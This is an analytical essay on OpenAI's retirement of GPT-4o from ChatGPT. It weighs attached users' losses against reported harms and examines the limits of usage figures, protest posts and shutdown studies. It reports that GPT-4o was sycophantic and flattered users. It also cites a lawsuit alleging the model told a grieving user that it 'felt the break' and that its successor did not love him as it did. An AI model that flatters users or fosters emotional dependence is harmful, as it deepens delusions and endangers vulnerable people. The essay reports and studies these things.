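# Weighing a small group's strong attachment to an AI model against usage and harm data

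## The GPT-4o retirement and the question it raises

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is an app that runs on a language model, the trained program that produces the replies. Companies now replace the model several times a year while keeping the same app. Most users hardly notice, but the change matters a great deal to the few who have built their writing, their working habits or what they describe as a friendship or romance around one model, and who find that its successor does not suit them. The decision is harder when the older model also appears to harm some of its users. The company must then weigh a large loss to one small group against harm to another, and its most readily available figures show only how many people use the model.

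OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced this decision over GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and withdrew it again in February 2026.

The *default model* is the one users get if they don't choose another. For most ChatGPT users, this was GPT-4o until August 2025. *Retirement* means ending access to a model, either in the consumer app or in the *API*, the interface programmers use to connect a model to their own software. *Legacy access* lets some users keep using an older model after it stops being the default. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. *Attached users* are people who would suffer a large practical or emotional loss if a particular model disappeared.

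### Six months of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

Much of GPT-4o's manner came from its training. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished in the Greek newspaper To Vima, OpenAI's researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates of the model on the users' preferences. People at the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users. In April 2025, an update made the model so sycophantic that users started baiting it. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and the chatbot answered that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI went back to the March version, which was still sycophantic.

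On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and seven other models from its consumer app. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 as the new default for all logged-in users, a single system that automatically switches between models. The next day, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost the old models, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison also quoted a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and roleplay. The user found GPT-5 different enough to get in the way of their work, which suggests that this kind of attachment is at least partly practical.

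The launch set off the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Within a day, on 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. In another post, which Willison (2025) quoted the same day, Altman added that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to offer legacy models. Three days later he admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their workflows "was a mistake", as Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* reported. By 12 August GPT-4o was back in the menu for everyone on a paid plan, the cheapest of which VentureBeat listed at $20 a month, but not for users of the free version. Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

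Over dinner with reporters that week, Altman conceded that the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade. It had not considered that some users had formed parasocial, or one-sided, relationships with its models. Altman put such users at "a very small percentage". With that estimate and the promise to watch usage, the company treated the question as one of numbers.

By the autumn, paying users had GPT-4o back, but OpenAI had begun sending the sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to other models even when the user had picked GPT-4o. Many users resented this. In the question session that OpenAI (2025) streamed on 28 October, they asked about GPT-4o so often that Altman remarked on it and skipped some of the questions.

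OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026, fifteen days before it took effect on 13 February. The company later gave users of two other old models 30 and 90 days. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that users set up within ChatGPT. Everyone else's old conversations moved to newer models. The API did not change, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to rebuild the model for themselves through it. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, found the campaign still active eight months after the retirement.

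### OpenAI's reasons

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI said it could retire the model now because it had used that feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that nearly all usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Reporters' estimates of that group ranged from about 100,000 people to several hundred thousand. Retiring old models, according to OpenAI, let it concentrate on the ones most people use. OpenAI did not mention harm to users.

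The Wall Street Journal report in To Vima gives a reason for the retirement that OpenAI left out. People briefed on the decision told the newspaper that officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because the company found its potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. Lawyers for people suing OpenAI say their lawsuits forced the company to retire the model.

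These accounts can all be true. The Journal's sources are anonymous and gave harm as one reason among others, so it is hard to judge how much concern about harm influenced the decision. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day, including GPT-5, which makes the retirement look routine. It also kept GPT-4o in the API, which suggests it was worried more about the consumer app than about anyone using the model. Still, the reported concern about harm is easy to believe, because Altman had voiced most of it in public three months earlier.

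At the October session, a user asked whether adults could keep GPT-4o permanently. Altman replied that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", but that it would not promise to keep the model forever and did not think it was healthy for minors. The Journal later called this a promise of access for paying adults, at least for now, which is more than Altman promised. When another user objected to the switching between models, Altman described GPT-4o as a model "that some users really love" and one that was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He thought most adults could use it without trouble, but that people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse, and that the company had a duty to adults who were in no condition to choose what they really wanted. He said a signed waiver would not change that, and drew a comparison with selling heroin. He also acknowledged that stopping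 something harmful stops some perfectly good use too.

It matters whether low usage or harm was the deciding reason. If low usage was decisive, OpenAI would have retired a harmless model with the same 0.1% usage, and would have kept an equally harmful one that millions of people chose every day. If harm was decisive, the 0.1% figure is not a reason for withdrawal and only indicates how many people the withdrawal would hurt.

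The Journal's reporters doubted that OpenAI could remove GPT-4o's harms and keep the rest. They wrote that its popularity and its potential for harm seemed to come from the same quality, its humanlike way of building emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people. Altman similarly said that a model able to help people work through their emotions could also encourage delusions in fragile users. OpenAI's later products rest on the more hopeful view that it can offer warmth as a setting while holding back the dangerous part. Many of GPT-4o's defenders did not feel that this had worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune that they found GPT-5.2 cold by comparison, and that they attributed the difference partly to the guardrails OpenAI had added to detect health concerns and discourage the relationships they valued.

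### People in both groups

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April and had since helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He cried when he learned of the retirement. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in January 2026 by the family of Austin Gordon, who was 40. According to the lawsuit, Gordon was also deeply attached to the model. He stopped using ChatGPT for several days during the switch to GPT-5, which felt cold to him. When GPT-4o came back, he told it with relief that he had "lost something". GPT-4o replied that it too had "felt the break", and that GPT-5 did not love him the way GPT-4o did. Gordon later killed himself, and his family holds the chatbot responsible.

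One of these stories is a man's own account, and the other is an allegation that no court has yet tested. Even so, the Gordon case shows how a simple count can mislead. Any survey of attached users in August 2025 would have counted him as benefiting from the model's return, but if his family is right, that return led to his death.

Research on people who report harm from chatbots suggests that he was not a rare exception among them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats in which the researchers could identify the model. All 19 people had expressed affection for the chatbot, as a companion or romantic partner, though the researchers set a low bar for affection and counted a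 message thanking the chatbot for being a good "lab partner". Other findings come closer to attachment in the strict sense. Participants devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and fear that the company would erase it was a constant theme. The researchers thought this fear fed delusions about AI developers, and one participant came to believe that a company had killed his AI girlfriend. For people in this state, withdrawing a model may itself be dangerous.

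*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger set of 185 reports, about half from the affected people themselves and half from relatives, partners or friends. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot (20%), only slightly ahead of creativity and leisure (19.5%) and emotional support (18.4%). The study recorded which product people used, but not which model. It is weaker evidence of overlap than the chat logs. It is also not fully independent of them, because both teams obtained material through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots.

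Both samples consist of people who came forward to report harm. They can show that harmed users are often attached, but not how many attached users come to harm, which is the number a company would need. Asking the users may not settle it either. Morrin and colleagues found that reports from relatives and friends mentioned loss of insight, a person's failure to recognise that something is wrong, 38 percentage points more often than first-hand reports did. The researchers allow that this may be because people with a delusion cannot see it, or because relatives write in only about the worst cases.

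### The decision in general form

The decision affects attached users, people the model harms, and everyone else, and the options are to keep the model, restrict it, or withdraw it. OpenAI limited GPT-4o to paying users from August 2025 and, from the autumn, also restricted it based on the content of the conversation. It then withdrew the model from the app but kept it in the API.

| Option | Attached users | People the model harms | Everyone else |
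|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Lose nothing | Harm continues | Bear a small cost in computing power and staff attention |
| Restrict | Keep the model if they meet the conditions | Harm falls if the conditions pick out those at risk | Little change |
| Withdraw | Lose the model; how badly depends on the replacement and the notice | This model's harm stops; the replacement may bring its own, and the loss may hurt those who were attached | Little change, or a simpler product |

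Choosing between the rows takes several judgements, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on the next. Two are factual. The first is an estimate of how much attached users would lose, given what they would use instead. A count of users does not measure this loss, and researchers have since studied the #keep4o protest with it in mind. The second is an estimate of the model's *excess harm*, the harm beyond what its users would suffer with the alternative. The alternative here is GPT-5, and Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats as well, but had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was any better.

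Better data would not settle two further questions. The first is whether it matters how the attachment arose. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on what users liked, and some of them came to love it. Some people may think these users' loss is as real as any other, whatever produced the attachment, while others may think a company should not be able to cite a dependence it created as a reason to keep supplying the product. The second question is about *aggregation*, or how to combine many people's gains and losses into one verdict. Someone who simply adds everything up may reach a different answer from someone who thinks that no number of disappointed users could outweigh a single death.

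Restriction is a real option only if some rule can separate the groups. A $20 subscription selects for willingness to pay, but attached users are very willing to pay, and the people most at risk may be too. Switching models mid-conversation targets the risk directly, but it also affects people like Estrella at the moments when, by their own account, GPT-4o helped them most. Someone must also have the authority to make these judgements. For GPT-4o that was OpenAI, which had consulted a council of outside experts on well-being about how to support attached users, and also had lawsuits to defend and subscriptions to sell.

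## What usage figures show and what they leave out

OpenAI gave one number in support of retiring GPT-4o, which was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This is a *usage share*, the fraction of a service's users who choose a given model in a given period. Most ChatGPT users could not choose GPT-4o because their plan did not include it, so the share among users who had access was higher than 0.1%.

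### The share among people who could choose

OpenAI's announcement left out how many people chose GPT-4o on a typical day and how many could have chosen it. Measuring the model's popularity among people who had access to it requires both numbers.

The number of people who picked the model depends on what OpenAI meant by "users". If it meant everyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week, 0.1% is about 900,000 people, based on the more than 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) four weeks after the announcement. If it meant everyone who uses ChatGPT on a given day, the number is smaller. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, mentioned only "hundreds of millions" of daily users. If there were 300 million, for example, 0.1% would be 300,000 people. The lowest press estimate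 of the group, 100,000, would require 100 million daily users, which is fewer than "hundreds of millions".

In early 2026, choosing GPT-4o still required a plan that cost at least $20 a month, according to the Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. That excluded free users and subscribers to Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in late February 2026, but that total includes Go subscribers as well as those on the two plans that offered GPT-4o, Plus at $20 and the more expensive Pro.

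The Information's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* describes internal forecasts that allow a rough estimate of how many subscribers each ChatGPT plan had. At the start of 2026, OpenAI expected Plus to lose 80% of its subscribers that year and end up with about 9 million, which implies that it started with about 45 million. OpenAI also expected Go to grow about 36-fold to 112 million, which implies a start of about 3 million. Pro had well under a million. These add up to 48 or 49 million, close to the total that OpenAI announced a few weeks later. Because the forecasts are rounded, the true number of Plus subscribers could have been anywhere from about 41 to 49 million.

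Workplace accounts add more uncertainty. OpenAI had over 9 million paying business users, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that the model's return in August 2025 covered business and education plans too. But according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Business, Enterprise, and Edu users*, older models appear in a workplace account only if someone has turned them on, and it is unclear how many employers did. The table therefore gives the result with and without these users.

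| What "users" means | 0.1% of them | Share of 45 million Plus and Pro subscribers | Share if all 9 million business users could choose too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 300 million daily users (an example) | 300,000 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Somewhere between one in 180 and one in 50 of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day, roughly 6 to 20 times the published share. The true rate is probably a little higher, because not every subscriber opens ChatGPT every day. If a third of subscribers didn't open it that day, the share among the rest would be 50% higher.

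Even 2% is a small minority, and OpenAI was right that most people had moved on. But a company might look harder at who those customers were if it heard "one in 50 paying customers" rather than "one in a thousand users".

A daily figure also doesn't show how many people use a model over a longer period. If 300,000 people choose GPT-4o on a typical day, they could be the same 300,000 every day, or some of 2.1 million people who each use it once a week. People who use it daily probably have far more to lose than people who use it weekly.

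GPT-4o's place in the menu also affected how many people used it. It returned to the main list of models in August 2025, but by early 2026, the Journal reported, users had to find it in a sub-menu and select it again for each new chat. People with a mild preference for it may well have forgotten or stopped bothering. The 0.1% figure therefore likely understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, though the people it does count probably wanted it quite a lot.

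### Defaults and rerouted chats

GPT-4o's earlier popularity is just as hard to interpret. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was the default model for 451 of the 641 days between its release and its retirement from ChatGPT. While it was the default, people used it without choosing it, and Willison thought that many stuck with it only because picking another model was confusing. When GPT-5 replaced it as the default, GPT-4o's share was bound to fall sharply, whatever people thought of the two models.

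OpenAI's data show how strong this effect is. Before GPT-5, users who wanted a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to pick one from the menu. GPT-5's *router*, software that switches between models automatically, made that choice for them. According to Altman's figures, quoted in Willison (2025), the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day then rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. Users' preferences are very unlikely to have changed that much in a few days.

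When Plus subscribers had to choose a model by hand, only 7% used the company's best models for hard problems on a given day. By comparison, 1% or 2% for GPT-4o, an old model in a sub-menu, is not negligible.

Use of reasoning models rose with the router, but that did not mean people liked what it gave them. An unnamed source cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI later rolled the router back for free users.

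The rerouting of sensitive conversations affected GPT-4o directly. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced it on 2 September. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a post that the company had begun testing it (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

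This safety measure makes the January figure harder to interpret. Someone who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations could select it and get answers from another model at the moments they cared about most. Some of these people may have stopped selecting it, and the figure would not distinguish them from people who no longer wanted it. OpenAI did not say whether a chat that began with GPT-4o and continued with another model counted as choosing GPT-4o.

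OpenAI set the price, designed the model menu and built the router before it measured demand for GPT-4o. Each of these decisions probably lowered the number of people who chose the model. OpenAI had other reasons for all three and may not have intended to reduce usage. But a company that can lower a model's usage in these ways should be careful about treating low usage as evidence of what users prefer.

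### Why usage still matters

A good argument for looking at usage anyway is that it affects how much it costs to keep a model for each person who benefits. Much of the total cost is the same however many people use the model, because engineers have to keep it running, check that new features of the app work with it, and fix safety problems. Suppose this work costs $10 million a year, an invented figure since OpenAI's announcement gave none. That is about $11 per user with 900,000 users but about $1,100 with 9,000, in which case the company could probably do more good by spending the money on something else.

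Money may not be the main constraint. OpenAI's stated reason was focus, and engineers working on GPT-4o have less time for the model that nearly everyone else uses. A long menu also inconveniences people who never use the old models. Willison called the old model picker "notoriously bad", and one aim of GPT-5 was to get rid of it. When a model's share of usage is very small, almost all of these burdens fall on people who get no benefit from it.

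Usage data also improve on protests by including people who keep quiet. Even if each of the roughly 20,000 signatures on the petitions to save GPT-4o came from a different daily user, the signers would be only 2% to 7% of the people who were choosing the model each day.

The argument about cost per person depends on the number of users, though, which a percentage doesn't show. A service with 900,000 users and a service with 900 million could both report that 0.1% of users choose an old model. A fixed cost of $10 million would come to about $11,000 for each of the 900 people who choose it at the small service, and about $11 for each of the 900,000 at the large one.

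GPT-4o's users were also paying customers. At $20 a month, 300,000 of them would bring in at least $72 million a year. Many would presumably stay subscribed without GPT-4o, so most of that money didn't depend on it, but the sum makes it hard to believe that the group was too small to serve. Part of the cost of running GPT-4o also continued after the retirement. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the ChatGPT version from the API four days later but left an older version, from November 2024, running there.

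Cost is therefore a sound reason to retire a model that hardly anyone uses, but retiring one with hundreds of thousands of daily users on those grounds requires actual cost figures.

### New Coke

Companies have misread popularity before. By 1985 Coca-Cola had been losing ground to Pepsi for 15 years and was losing to it in blind taste tests. The company tested a sweeter formula on nearly 200,000 people, who preferred it to the original. On 23 April it launched the new drink and withdrew the old one.

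The reaction to New Coke was furious. According to The Coca‑Cola Company's *New Coke*, calls to its consumer hotline rose from 400 a day to 1,500 by June. Klein (2015), in *Why Coca-Cola’s ‘New Coke’ Flopped*, puts the June figure at 8,000, which may include calls to other phone lines. Some people filled their basements with the old drink. After 79 days the company brought it back as Coca-Cola Classic.

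The taste tests were probably accurate about taste, but they measured which of two drinks people preferred, while the company was deciding whether to take one away. Klein writes that researchers never asked people how they would feel if the new formula replaced the old one. That may be a little too strong, since other accounts say 10% to 12% of testers were angry at the idea of the new drink becoming Coca-Cola and said they might stop drinking it. Either way, the company based its decision on the average response. Its president, Donald Keough, later admitted that all its research had failed to measure "the deep and abiding emotional attachment to original Coca-Cola".

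The American Marketing Association's *The Power of Narrative* disputes that Coca-Cola misjudged its customers. It calls New Coke "an incontestably better product" and blames a few vocal protesters, whom the media amplified until others joined in complaining. That account is a good reason not to treat an online campaign as a measure of how many people care. But Coca-Cola then sold both drinks side by side, and Klein reports that Classic quickly outsold the new one. The publicity may have helped Classic, though it is impossible to say by how much, but people were now choosing with their own money between two products that were both easy to get. GPT-4o never had a comparable test against GPT-5, because by the time ChatGPT offered both, GPT-5 was the default and GPT-4o was behind a paywall.

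Unlike GPT-4o, the old Coca-Cola was not suspected of driving some of its users into delusions, so the company had little reason not to bring it back once it understood how attached people were. Usage figures for GPT-4o could be misleading about harm as well as attachment, as OpenAI had already found with the same model.

### The April 2025 update

Before OpenAI changes the model in ChatGPT, it runs an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product.

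In April 2025 OpenAI was testing several candidates to replace the version of GPT-4o then in use. One of them, known inside the company as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. HH had also done well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. None of those tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022.

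OpenAI has experienced staff try out each new version in what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought HH felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change of tone. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

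The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April, and OpenAI began rolling it back the following Monday. According to the company, the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked good separately. One gave more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up even if getting such answers every day for months could be bad for them.

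The ratings and return visits show that people liked HH, at least in small doses. But someone may come back to a chatbot every day because it is useful or because it flatters them, and both count as success if success is measured by return visits. GPT-4o's usage share has the same problem. If the model had made more people dependent on it, its share would have risen, and OpenAI's figure would have looked like a stronger reason to keep it.

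OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. But usage remained a target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and that he linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

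### Figures that would make a usage share informative

A company that cites low usage as a reason to retire a model could publish a few more figures alongside it. It would already have most of them:

- **How many people chose the model** in a day, a week and a month, and what the company means by "users".
- **How many people could have chosen it**, by type of plan, including the workplace accounts where it was switched on.
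- **How much they used it.** Someone who has nearly all their conversations with one model is in a different position from someone who tries it once a month.
- **How often another model answered instead**, and whether people chose the old model less after this rerouting began.
- **What it costs to keep the model**, in money and staff time, and how much of that the company would go on paying anyway because it still offers the model to other customers.
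- **How many people choose it when choosing is easy.** The company could find this out with an ordinary A/B test. It would take a random sample of subscribers, show them the old and new models side by side, and have the app remember their choice for the next chat. If the old model's share stayed at 1% or 2%, low demand would be a convincing explanation. If it rose to 10%, the sub-menu had been hiding most of the people who wanted it.

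## Measuring how much attached users would lose

Even an exact count of the people who prefer GPT-4o would not show how much each of them would lose without it. Someone who finds GPT-5 slightly stiff and someone who relies on GPT-4o to get through the night each count as one user. They differ in *preference intensity*, which is how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Protests are the easiest evidence of intensity to collect but also the weakest, and studies of people who lost a chatbot are better. Surveys that make people choose between the model and something else come closest to giving a company a number it can compare with the harm.

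### What protest posts show

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then brought it back. Two researchers read all 1,482 posts. About 27% expressed *relational attachment*, treating the model as a friend or companion. Another 13% expressed *instrumental dependency*, or reliance on the model for work and other tasks, but nearly half of these posts also described a bond. One user called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business". The split is rough because Lai's main text counts one-sided emotional bonds as relational, while the codebook lists them under instrumental dependency. More than half of the posts fitted none of the researchers' categories.

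Lai also used word lists to look for what turned private complaints into demands about rights. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Talk of friendship and grief was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. The link between coercion and rights is not very surprising, because complaining that a company "forced" something on you is already close to arguing about rights. But it suggests that part of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. If the company had given more notice, it might have faced less protest even though users were losing just as much.

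Wu covered a much longer period, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. A language model sorted the posts. Of those clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to what OpenAI had done. Each post could count towards at most two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
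|---|---|
| Trust and the continuity of a relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised support and a shared history of work | 11% |

Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human coder, whose agreement with the models was moderate to good, so small gaps between the percentages mean little. It is clearer that many posts were about something other than the writer's own loss. In 46% of the 27,560 posts with a demand, the writer wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% the writer wanted access to GPT-4o kept or restored. Writers asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1%, so the posts are a poor basis for putting a price on the loss.

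These percentages describe posts, and a few people wrote a large share of them. In Lai's sample, ten accounts produced 28% of the posts, while more than half of the 381 accounts posted only once. Wu's accounts averaged about ten posts each. Even if those 6,270 accounts all belonged to different daily users of GPT-4o, they would be only about 2% of a group of 300,000. The other 98% might hardly care, or they might care a great deal but be too embarrassed to say so publicly. Embarrassment is plausible, since 13% of the posts with a demand objected to the way others portrayed GPT-4o's users. Posts may also overstate attachment, because, as Lai points out, people write them for an audience and may heighten their grief or outrage for effect.

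Measured attachment also varies by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the switch and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes this gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. The sample is small and almost all from X, so the gap may partly reflect who uses X in each country. Either way, a company that read only English posts could badly misjudge how attached its users are.

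### Why people who cannot leave are loud

Lai and Wu both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 distinction between *exit* and *voice*. People who are unhappy with a product can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Someone without a good alternative can only complain, while someone who has one can switch, and the company may notice only a cancelled subscription.

Lai argues that many GPT-4o users were in this position because they believed their companion could not exist anywhere else. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Moving to a competitor was also hard in practice because people had built their work and habits around ChatGPT. In Lai's sample, 39% of the replies were addressed to Sam Altman, where complaints might have some effect.

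Wu's figures fit this account. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, although lack of an equivalent was a common reason for wanting GPT-4o back. But people who had found a good substitute had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the sample would contain few of them however many there were.

The volume of protest therefore depends on how much people lose, whether they can go elsewhere, and probably whether they expect complaining to work. OpenAI gave in within a day in August 2025, which may well have encouraged people to try again in February. Two users could suffer equally while one campaigns for months and the other cancels without complaining. To find users like the second, a company would have to look at cancellations and ask people why they left.

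### What happened when people lost a chatbot

The companion app Soulmate shut down after giving its users about a week's notice, and the researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of them around that time. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them described a complex emotional and technological event, often a literal or metaphorical death, and that many tried to rebuild the companion on another service. According to Lai's summary of the same study, how people coped depended on what they took the companion to be. Those who saw it as a persona that could move tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it was bound to the app grieved for an irreversible death. Two equally heavy users could therefore lose very different amounts in the same shutdown.

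There is more evidence on Replika, another companion app. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts grew fivefold, but only from 0.13% to 0.65%. Mentions of refunds rose far more, from 3 posts to 321, so much of the reaction was ordinary customer anger.

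The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. Automated counts of emotion can evidently overstate grief considerably.

It is unclear how far the Replika findings apply to ChatGPT. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of reactions to the Replika update with reactions to ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. Replika users expressed more sadness and poorer mental health, and more often wrote that the companion's persona was completely gone. For both apps, though, users who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old one. The average ChatGPT user probably lost less than the average Replika user, but that average is a poor guide to how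 much the most attached ChatGPT users lost.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that Replika and other things they liked no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, the users rated how much they would mourn Replika at 64, compared with 75 for a pet, 55 for a favourite game character and 47 for a favourite brand. They rated their expected disappointment at 75 for both Replika and a favourite app. A company that asked only about disappointment could therefore conclude that a companion was like any other popular app. The sample probably leans towards committed users, because Replika's chief executive helped the researchers recruit through the company's official forums. People may also be wrong about how they would feel.

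Do and colleagues looked for a pattern across 19 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. They had listed 30 such occasions, but only 19 had enough Reddit data to analyse. For each one they gathered posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after, about 7.1 million in all. They used software to estimate the share of each day's posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and to score the emotional tone of language about grief. A statistical model projected the earlier trends forward, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes unrelated to the event. The researchers then measured how far the actual figures jumped from the projection on the day of the change, and whether the trend afterwards was different.

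On average, anxiety, stress and suicidal expression rose immediately, and language about grief became more intense. The increases were larger on several measures when the change removed something that had supported the relationship, or when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations.

This is the broadest evidence available that withdrawal can hurt people, but it has some weaknesses as a measure of loss. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction, so a typical update would probably have a smaller effect than their average. They also measured whole forums, whose tone can become more negative because members feel worse or because unhappy members post more and contented ones post less. The software was trained to detect suicidal language using posts from a forum for people in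 crisis, so it may have misclassified some posts mourning a chatbot's "death".

### How long the distress lasts

Users who are miserable for a year lose far more than users who are miserable for a month, but the evidence on duration is poor. De Freitas and colleagues report that negative posts stayed above their earlier level for nearly a month, except on 25 February. Their data end with February, and the mood had not clearly lifted by then. Do and colleagues stopped observing after two weeks.

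*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) tracked opinion in 668,000 Reddit posts about chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025. It found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1, released three months later. This suggests the general mood among ChatGPT users improved within months. It does not show that the people who had grieved for GPT-4o felt better, because they may have stopped posting or moved to other forums. GPT-4o was also back on paid plans for most of that time, so many of them had not lost it.

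How a company ends access may affect how long people suffer. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people who believed a change could be reversed got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. Those who had chosen to end the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. GPT-4o's users had good reason to think its retirement could be reversed, since OpenAI had reversed it once and still offered a version through the API. Some of the distress after February 2026 may therefore have come from the earlier return, although nobody has tested this.

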